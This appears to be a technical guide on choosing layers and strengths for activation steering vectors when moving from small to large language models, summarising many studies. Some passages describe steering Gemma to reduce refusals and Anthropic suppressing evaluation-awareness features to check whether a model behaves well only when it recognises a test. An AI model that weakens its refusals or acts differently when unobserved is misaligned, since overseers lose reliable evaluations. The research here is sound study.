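This kind of ceiling can make a model look resistant to steering. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of refusing in two models. If the first model refuses with a probability of 0.60, steering raises it to 0.80. If the second starts at 0.95, steering raises it only to 0.98. The measured effect in the second model is about one-seventh as large, although the log-odds changed by the same amount. If the larger Llama 2 models refused more to begin with, this could explain part of the decline. An engineer can check by comparing log-odds or by steering in the opposite direction.

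A change of model family or generation is also easy to mistake for a change of size. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa, which tries to make answers more factual by contrasting the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32% in the first Llama 7B, but lowered it from 37% to 34% in Llama 2 70B. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because DoLa didn't help Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B either. DoLa adds no steering vector, so these results don't carry over directly to steering, but the same mistake is possible with any method tuned on one model.

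Steering is more likely to break down in longer answers. If each token has a 0.1% chance of setting off repetition, 12% of answers break down within 128 tokens and 86% within 2,000. A coefficient that worked on short answers from the small model can therefore fail on long ones from the large model. Steering can also change the length of answers, and the effect can differ between models. Deshpande and colleagues found that stronger steering mostly shortened the answers of OLMo 2 7B but consistently lengthened those of the 32B model.

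Models trained to reason at length might also correct themselves more, since they often check their work even without steering. But Llama 3.3 70B had no such training, and the self-correction study tested no reasoning models. Vitenko's results suggest that large reasoning models can still be steered, because a vector shortened the reasoning even of Qwen3 235B, though at twice the relative strength that the 8B model needed.

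Larger models need more memory, so they are often quantized, which means their weights are stored with fewer bits. Quantization seems to have little effect on a vector's direction. Bhandari and Wade found that vectors built at 16-bit and 8-bit precision were very similar, and that vectors from a 4-bit format differed only somewhat more. In the 17-model study, researchers tested Qwen3 32B with 8-bit and 16-bit weights and measured a steering effect of 4.9 at one precision and 4.3 at the other.

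That check doesn't cover the two largest models in the study, which ran in 4-bit form, where the residual norm may also differ.

### Telling the causes apart

The output alone can mislead because several causes of failure look the same in the text. For example, Billa tried to turn completions about London into completions about Paris. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector left the text unchanged at the middle layer, layer 13 of 26, but at layer 22 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris". In OLMo 2 1B, steering had no effect at layer 8 of 16 and a clear effect at layer 13. Someone who tried only the middle layer would have concluded that both models resist steering.

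Word probabilities can show whether steering nearly worked. When Billa's models failed to give the target word, that word still ranked second to fifth in 10% to 35% of cases, and a somewhat larger coefficient might be enough for those. In 30% to 90% of failures, the activation initially pointed away from the concept, which Billa takes as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge.

Steering vectors also work poorly for some behaviours. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for a plain prompt. But for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for the prompt. A vector that fails at such a task on a 70B model may not have worked on the smaller model either.

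They also found that vectors built from more examples tolerated larger coefficients. An engineer who uses fewer examples on the large model to save money may therefore get a vector that degrades the text at a smaller coefficient. Over-steered answers in their tests were less relevant to the question as well as less fluent. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

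| Cause | Sign in the outputs | Check that tells it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient too small for the norm | text almost the same as without steering | raise the relative strength in small steps; the behaviour appears while the text is still fluent |
| Coefficient too large | repetition, favoured words, answers that ignore the question | halve the coefficient; fluent text returns with the behaviour still present |
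| Wrong layer | no effect at first, then broken text without the behaviour | try other layers at the same relative strength; one of them works |
| Additions accumulate over many layers | broken text although the strength at each layer looks modest | steer one layer at the same strength; fluency returns |
| Poor vector | changes unrelated to the behaviour | compare with random vectors of the same length, then rebuild from more examples |
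| Behaviour depends on knowledge | right tone but wrong or missing facts | ask for the behaviour in a prompt; the prompt succeeds where every steering setting fails |
| Behaviour already near its ceiling | unsteered answers already show it | steer the other way; the effect is much larger |
| Quantization | same vector works at 16-bit but not at 4-bit | measure the norm and rebuild the vector at the precision in use |
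| Visible self-correction | phrases such as "wait, that's not right", then a return to the question | count restarts with and without steering, and remove any request for self-checking from the prompt |
| Silent cancellation | fluent text with a weak effect at every layer tried | compare the steered and unsteered streams at later layers; the difference along the vector shrinks faster than in the small model |

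## How can settings be chosen when a full sweep is too expensive?

Sweeping an 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters takes about 25 times as much compute as sweeping a 32-layer model with 7 billion. An engineer can avoid most of that compute by testing only a few layers and strengths around the values that worked on the small model. Methods that predict the layer without steering need even less compute, but so far they suit only a narrow class of tasks. Adaptive rules still require a search, because each has its own parameter to tune.

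### What a sweep costs

A sweep that tries nine coefficients at every layer, with 100 prompts per setting, needs 32 × 9 × 100 = 28,800 generations on a 32-layer model and 72,000 on an 80-layer model. Each token also takes about ten times as much compute at 70B as at 7B, because a standard transformer uses nearly all its parameters for every token. The last column of the table gives the compute as an equivalent number of generations on the 7B model.

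| Search | Model | Generations | Cost in 7B generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| every layer, nine coefficients | 7B, 32 layers | 28,800 | 28,800 |
| every layer, nine coefficients | 70B, 80 layers | 72,000 | 720,000 |
| five layers, five relative strengths | 70B, 80 layers | 2,500 | 25,000 |

Searching five layers and five strengths on the large model therefore takes slightly less compute than the full sweep on the small one. At 200 tokens per answer, the search generates 500,000 tokens, compared with 14.4 million for a full sweep. The amount of scoring falls in the same proportion, since a judge model usually has to read every answer.

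Two shortcuts save work without losing any information. If one of the nine coefficients is zero, the answers at that coefficient are the same for every layer, so one unsteered run replaces 80 and saves 7,900 generations. The engineer can also record the residual stream at every layer in one pass over the contrasting examples, so building 80 vectors takes hardly longer than building one.

The early rounds of a search can use fewer prompts, although this makes the results less precise. If steering succeeds on half the prompts, the standard error of the measured success rate is 5 percentage points with 100 prompts, 11 with 20 and 22 with five. Twenty prompts are enough to discard a layer where steering does nothing, but too few to distinguish a setting that works 60% of the time from one that works 65%, so the engineer should use larger samples for the last few candidates.

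The engineer can also skip generation and read the model's probabilities for two fixed answers, which takes one pass per prompt. Raj chose layers this way. But a setting chosen on answer letters may not work in free text, and Raj's results include a clear case of this.

### Predicting the layer without steering

Billa proposes a measure that needs no steering and no training. It is based on the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix W to the residual stream at an earlier layer ℓ:

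A(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the top-scoring word in Norm(h_ℓ) W is the correct next word

For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the correct word is "France". The recommended layer for steering is the one where A is highest, because a steering vector also reaches the output through W. If the model already represents the concept in a form that W can decode, adding more of it should directly raise the score of the correct word.

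Billa tested this on five kinds of task in Gemma 2 2B by steering at each of its 26 layers and recording how much the target word's probability rose. The table compares the best layer with the layers chosen by three rules that need less compute.

| Task | Best of all layers | Highest A | Second-to-last layer | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences, such as days of the week | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
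| Opposites, plurals and past tenses | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

With the final layer excluded, the measure selected the best layer, or one practically as good, in all five tasks. When Billa allowed the final layer, the measure selected it for geography, but steering at that layer had 0.1% of the best possible effect. Billa's summary therefore reports success in only four of the five tasks.

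The probe in the last column is a logistic regression that Billa trained to recognize the target answer from the full residual stream. Its accuracy was above 93% at every layer, including the first, for all five tasks. Because the stream has 2,304 entries, a probe can find a direction that separates almost any two groups of prompts, whether or not later layers use that direction. A probe that does well at every layer gives no reason to prefer one. Steering at the probe's best layer had almost no effect for sequences but worked reasonably well for arithmetic, possibly by luck.

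The "tuned lens", a logit lens with a learned correction at each layer to make early layers easier to read, didn't help either. It picked the best layer for geography, but its choice for analogies gave 8% of the best effect, and its choice for arithmetic slightly lowered the target word's probability. Billa argues that the uncorrected lens is the better guide because the steering vector passes through W but not through the learned correction.

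The measure is less useful for large models than these results suggest. Always using the second-to-last layer would have matched it on three tasks and reached 92% and 79% of its effect on the other two. The vectors for two of the tasks also came from only three or four target prompts. Across the four transformer families that Billa tested, A stayed at zero for the first 70–80% of the layers, so using it will always lead to a late layer, somewhere above layer 56 in an 80-layer model. A late layer is reasonable for a vector that should make the model say "Paris", but the refusal vectors for Llama 2 worked best at a relative depth of about 0.4.

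The saving is also largest on tasks where a full sweep takes little compute. Billa estimates that the measure takes about a thirtieth of the compute needed to try every layer of a 32-layer model. But on tasks with a one-word answer, trying every layer doesn't require generating text. For 80 layers and 100 prompts, it takes 8,000 passes over prompts of about ten tokens, or about 80,000 tokens. A sweep over free text takes far more compute, but the measure isn't defined for free text because there is no single correct next word.

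For refusal, Billa therefore used a different score, which measures how well the refusal direction itself separates harmful from harmless prompts. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the score rose from 65% at the first layer to 100% at layer 13, and it correlated at 0.945 with the steering effect over the eight layers tested. The score tests only the refusal direction, whereas a trained probe could separate the prompts using some other direction. It needs almost no extra compute on a large model, since the engineer has already recorded the activations. However, both the score and the effect were high from layer 8 upwards, so the score is better at ruling out early layers than at picking the best one.

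The measure may be most useful for deciding whether to search at all. Billa suggests giving up on a difference-of-means vector if A does not exceed 0.05 at any layer, and going ahead if it exceeds 0.1. The check can even be run on a different model. Across about two dozen concepts, the highest A on a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters correlated at 0.85 with the steering effect on Llama 3.1 8B. One exception was odd and even numbers, where the highest A was 0.27 but steering had almost no effect. When Billa multiplied that steering vector by W, the word "odd" ranked below 13,000th. Finding a vector's top words this way takes one multiplication, so it makes sense to do it before searching for settings to steer a one-word concept.

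### Searching coarsely, then finely

A two-stage search tests widely spaced settings first, then more closely spaced ones around the best. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used a version that needs very little compute to tune vectors for 36 writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhyme, on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They took two candidate layers, 16 and 20, from earlier work. At each layer they tried whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5, with five questions per setting. They kept the setting with the strongest style among those whose coherence averaged at least 75 out of 100. Then they varied the coefficient around that value in steps of 0.1, up to 0.5 in each direction, and applied the same rule. The search ended early if a setting scored at least 90 for style and met the coherence minimum. The search takes at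 most about 100 answers per vector.

The first stage is a sensible way to find the coefficient to the nearest whole number, but the second uses steps too small to compare reliably with five questions. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, an average over five questions has a standard error of about 9 points. The highest-scoring of eleven neighbouring coefficients would then probably come first by chance. Twenty questions and steps of 0.25 would make better use of a similar amount of compute.

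If the engineer tests only two layers, they also can't discover that both are poor choices. This risk is greater for large models, because there is less earlier work to draw candidates from.

Subbiah and colleagues tuned their steering settings on short general questions, then applied the vectors while the model wrote emails and summaries. Many styles were much weaker in these tasks, especially in summaries. Someone who tunes on convenient prompts may therefore have to repeat the search on the real task, which takes more work than using realistic prompts from the start.

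They set the coefficient for combining several styles by a rule instead of a sweep. They rescaled the vectors to length 1, averaged them, and multiplied the result by twice the mean length of the original vectors at that layer. This gave coefficients of 30 and 58 at layers 16 and 20 of Qwen, but 4 and 8 at the same layers of Llama. With two styles at once, average coherence stayed above 75 in all four cases. This kind of rule gives a reasonable first guess for a new model because it uses vector lengths measured on that model.

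Raj's search covers more layers. The first stage steers at every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1 and finds the layer where the two results differ most. The second stage tests nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at that layer and its eight nearest neighbours. For each of these nine layers, Raj adds the largest increase in the behaviour to the size of the largest decrease, and picks the layer with the highest sum. An engineer who only wants to reduce a behaviour could rank the layers by the decrease alone.

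On a 32-layer model, the first stage tests 64 nonzero settings and the second tests 72, for a total of 136. Testing the same eight nonzero coefficients at every layer would take 256. On an 80-layer model, the two stages test 232 settings, compared with 640 for the full sweep. The first stage accounts for 160 of the 232, and scanning only every fourth layer would reduce that to 40.

The second stage needs adjusting too, because a nine-layer window covers 28% of a 32-layer model but only 11% of an 80-layer one. To cover the same share of the larger model, the window has to span 22 or 23 layers, and the engineer can test every second or third one. The first stage should also use the same relative strength at every layer.

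After the first behaviour, the search can be much smaller. Raj selected layers separately for seven behaviours, and within each model they fell close together:

| Model | Layers selected for seven behaviours | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11–13 of 32 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12–16 of 32 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 13–15 of 32 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17–19 of 28 | 0.63–0.70 |

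(Layer numbers start from 0.) If the same holds for an 80-layer model, an engineer who has found a good layer for sycophancy could start looking for a good corrigibility layer within about five layers of it, as long as the method stays the same.

### Carrying the vector over from a small model

A third way to save effort is to build the vector on a small model and translate it for the large one. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models with the same tokenizer and similar training data represent text in nearly the same way, up to a linear map:

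h_large ≈ A h_small + p

Fitting the matrix A and the constant vector p for Gemma 2 2B and 9B took ten million tokens, and a training run took about 200 minutes on one machine.

For a steering vector, the constant p should drop out. The vector is a difference between two activations, and mapping both of them gives

(A h⁺ + p) − (A h⁻ + p) = A (h⁺ − h⁻) = A v

However, Bello and colleagues give the mapped vector as Av + p, where the offset p is unrelated to the behaviour. It is safer to use the matrix A alone, as Vitenko did when transferring a direction from Qwen3 1.7B to larger Qwen3 models.

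Bello and colleagues tested the mapped vectors on 13 sets of two-answer questions about attitudes and personality. For each question, they measured how much the 9B model preferred one answer to the other, once when steered with its own vector and once when steered with the vector mapped from the 2B model. The average correlation between the two measurements ranged from 0.73 for preferring immediate rewards to 0.98 for believing that no human is watching.

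Those correlations are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because both runs share the 9B model's unsteered tendencies on each question. At a strength of zero, the correlation would be exactly 1, however bad the mapped vector was. Correlating the changes from the unsteered answers would be a stricter test.

The refusal experiment is more convincing because the researchers looked at the steered behaviour directly. A vector mapped from the 2B chat model reduced refusals in the 9B model about as well as one built in the 9B model itself, though they averaged only 15 samples at each strength. They still had to sweep layers and strengths on both models to find a layer that worked in each before fitting the map between those two layers.

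The layers that Bello and colleagues connected are also a poor guide to choosing a layer by its depth. They recommend using layers at similar relative depths, but their maps join layer 20 of the 2B model, which has 26 layers, to layer 20 of the 9B model, which has 42. The relative depths are therefore 0.77 and 0.48. The transfer still worked, perhaps because a fitted map can make up for some mismatch.

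Mapping therefore replaces only the step of building the vector, which usually takes the least compute. A difference of means needs a few hundred pairs of short prompts. Fitting the map took ten million tokens, 20 times as many as the search over five layers and five strengths generates, although a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text. The mapped vector may also be somewhat worse. On Qwen3 8B, Vitenko saved 26.7% of tokens with a difference-of-means vector built on that model, but 22.0% with one mapped from the 1.7B model.

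A map is worth fitting if the vector took a lot of work to make, or if the engineer wants to transfer dozens of vectors with it. The first reason applied to Vitenko, whose main direction came from an extra pair of models trained to describe the 1.7B model's activations in words. In both studies, the steering strength still had to suit the larger model. Apart from Vitenko's step from 1.7B to 235B within one model family, nobody has tested how large a size gap such a map can bridge for steering.

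Moving vectors between models without a fitted map has worked poorly. Tandon (2025), in *Can Abstract Concepts from LLM Improve SLM Performance?*, took vectors from three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and used them in seven mostly smaller ones, matching layers by number. Tandon used validation questions to choose the strength from 19 values between 0.01 and 1. Of 63 test scores, 51 changed by less than one percentage point. Changes that small mean little, because the unsteered score of one small model on the same maths test ranged from 10.7% to 19.9% between runs. Tandon nevertheless counts the results as a consistent improvement.

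### Choosing a coefficient under a capability limit

A search that only maximizes the behaviour tends to end at the strongest setting that still produces readable text, and that setting may have made the model worse at other things. Raj's method limits the loss in advance. It has four steps:

1. Build the vector on one set of examples and choose the layer on a second set, looking only at the behaviour.
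2. At that layer, measure accuracy on three benchmarks at every coefficient: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a short text continues).
3. Discard every coefficient that might lower any of the three by more than the limit, and keep the one with the largest behavioural gain among the rest. If none passes, leave the model unsteered.
4. Freeze the layer and coefficient, and test both the behaviour and the benchmarks on questions that played no part in the choice.

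In the third step, Raj compares the limit with the lower end of the loss's 95% confidence interval rather than with the measured loss. A coefficient passes only if the data make a loss beyond the limit unlikely.

Raj applied the method to 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. The last step keeps a setting if the behaviour still changes as intended and the model still passes all three benchmarks.

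| Limit on lost accuracy | Cases with a nonzero setting | Behaviour confirmed | Benchmarks confirmed | Both confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages exclude cases where no coefficient passed, which makes the strictest limit look better than it is. Across all 56 cases, Raj confirmed a working setting in 16% with a limit of 1 point, 71% with 3 points and 77% with 5 points, so most of the gain comes from raising the limit from 1 point to 3.

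The average gain in the behaviour itself, over 109 distinct settings, was almost the same on new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Most of the failures at the 1-point limit were on the benchmarks, where 15 of the 24 settings failed.

Noise is probably part of the reason. Suppose steering changes 6% of the answers on a benchmark, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, so accuracy stays the same. With 1,500 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.06/1,500), or 0.63 points, and the lower end of the 95% interval is about −1.2 points. This harmless setting would fail a 1-point limit but easily pass a 3-point one. Raj also warns that uncertainty from the limited number of questions may explain many failures at the strictest limit. An engineer who needs a 1-point guarantee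 has to use several times as many questions.

Selecting the coefficient with the largest gain adds to the problem, because that coefficient is often the one closest to the limit and sometimes passes only by luck. Choosing a coefficient under a 2-point limit and confirming it under a 3-point limit would leave a margin, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The 3-point settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K and also raised the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6% on average. The increase in perplexity closely followed the relative strength (a rank correlation of 0.82), so the weaker of two settings with nearly the same gain is the better choice, even if both pass. Raj also chose the layer before looking at the benchmarks, so another layer might have given a slightly smaller gain with much less harm to accuracy and perplexity.

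As a harder test, Raj used the 3-point settings to generate free-text answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended when steered in either direction. Steering against hallucination made it slightly more common, although the vectors had been chosen because they shifted answers to the two-answer questions. In 12 of the 288 groups of answers, all from Llama 3.1 8B, at least one answer hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. Two-answer questions can narrow a search with little compute, but the final choice needs to be tested on text of the kind and length users will see.

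All four of Raj's models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The procedure doesn't depend on size, but a larger model could lose more or less accuracy for the same behavioural gain, so an engineer can't assume that a 3-point limit will again leave a usable setting in most cases.

### What Anthropic reports about steering its production models

Laboratories steer models much larger than the ones in most of these studies, and the most detailed settings come from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over short stories about a character who feels it and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which the residual stream varies across emotionally neutral text.

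They give both settings as ratios. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and they state all steering strengths relative to the average residual norm at the steered layer, measured over a large dataset. Two-thirds is close to the 0.7 depth Vitenko used on Qwen3, and in an 80-layer model it would be layer 53.

One experiment tested whether emotions affect what the model prefers. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers steered on the words describing half of the activities. They used a strength of 0.5 across the middle layers, which their earlier analysis had found to matter for this behaviour. These layers were not the same as the layer they mostly read from.

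They scored the preferences on the Elo scale used in chess. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

Half the residual norm is a large steering strength, and it isn't a safe default for generating text. In this experiment the researchers steered only the words for certain activities in the prompt and then read the probabilities of the answers A and B, so the model didn't have to write anything coherent under steering. An engineer copying the setting would also need to know whether 0.5 is the strength at each middle layer or the total across them, because additions at many layers accumulate.

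*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, which repeats part of the work on Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the original is hard to follow exactly because it explains its method at a high level and comes without code.

Anthropic also steers new models during safety testing to find out whether they behave well only because they recognize a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers had found that features related to evaluations became more active during post-training, so they steered the model along those features before its release. Anthropic also describes interpretability experiments as part of the alignment assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on the model's abilities and safety. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes the passage about an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed vectors for evaluation awareness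 and measured the effect on the model's behaviour.

The useful lesson from the emotion study is to report the layer as a share of the model's depth and the strength as a share of the residual norm, so that another engineer can try the same setting on a model with a different number of layers and a different norm.

### A procedure for an 80-layer model

Suppose the engineer has a vector that works at layer 13 of a 32-layer model with a relative strength of 0.2, and wants the same behaviour in an 80-layer model from the same family. The following steps combine the methods above. The last column shows what researchers have tested and what is inferred.

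| Step | What to do | Cost on the large model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sweep the small model with realistic prompts. Record the layer, the relative strength and which tokens were steered. | none | tested at 7B–8B |
| 2 | Run the contrasting examples through the large model and build a new vector at each candidate layer. | one pass per example | tested up to 70B |
| 3 | Measure the median residual norm at those layers over generated tokens, at the precision in use. | about 100 generations | measuring norms tested up to 70B; using them to set the strength partly inferred |
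| 4 | Choose layers 25, 29, 33, 37 and 41. | none | tested for refusal in Llama 2; inferred for other behaviours |
| 5 | Choose relative strengths of 0.1, 0.14, 0.2, 0.28 and 0.4. | none | inferred from the twofold range in Qwen3 |
| 6 | Try all 25 settings on 20 prompts each and discard those with broken text. | 500 generations | two-stage search tested at 7B–8B; inferred at 70B |
| 7 | Compare the best layer and its four nearest neighbours at three strengths, on 100 prompts. | 1,500 generations | as for step 6 |
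| 8 | Check the winner against a 3-point limit on several benchmarks. If it fails, try the next lower strength. | about 4,400 questions per strength, and as many unsteered | tested at 7B–8B; inferred at 70B |
| 9 | Freeze the setting. Test it on new prompts and new benchmark questions, next to a random vector of the same length. | a few hundred generations and about 4,200 questions per version | tested at 7B–8B; inferred at 70B |

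Steps 6 and 7 take 2,000 generations, less than 3% of the full sweep. If the residual norm at layer 33 is 20 and the vector has length 1, the five relative strengths correspond to coefficients of 2, 2.8, 4, 5.6 and 8.

The benchmark check can take more compute than the search if the engineer runs it at every strength, as Raj did. An engineer who starts with the winning strength and moves down only after a failure usually has to check just one or two. The benchmark questions don't need long answers, so each takes much less compute than a generation.

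Step 4 needs different layers for a vector that should make the model produce a particular word. The engineer can use Billa's measure to find a candidate late layer with very little computation, then add that layer and a few neighbouring ones to the grid. For any other behaviour, the engineer can check how well the vector separates the two sets of examples at each layer, which can help rule out layers that are too early.

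If the best result in step 6 is at the edge of the grid, the engineer should extend the grid before going on. If no setting works, the engineer should try higher strengths if the text is unchanged at the highest strength, or finer steps if the text is broken.

If a setting fails in step 9, the engineer should go back to step 7 and set aside new test questions for the next frozen setting. After trying the runner-up and other settings on the same questions, the engineer could find one that passes by chance, so a pass would no longer confirm that the setting works.
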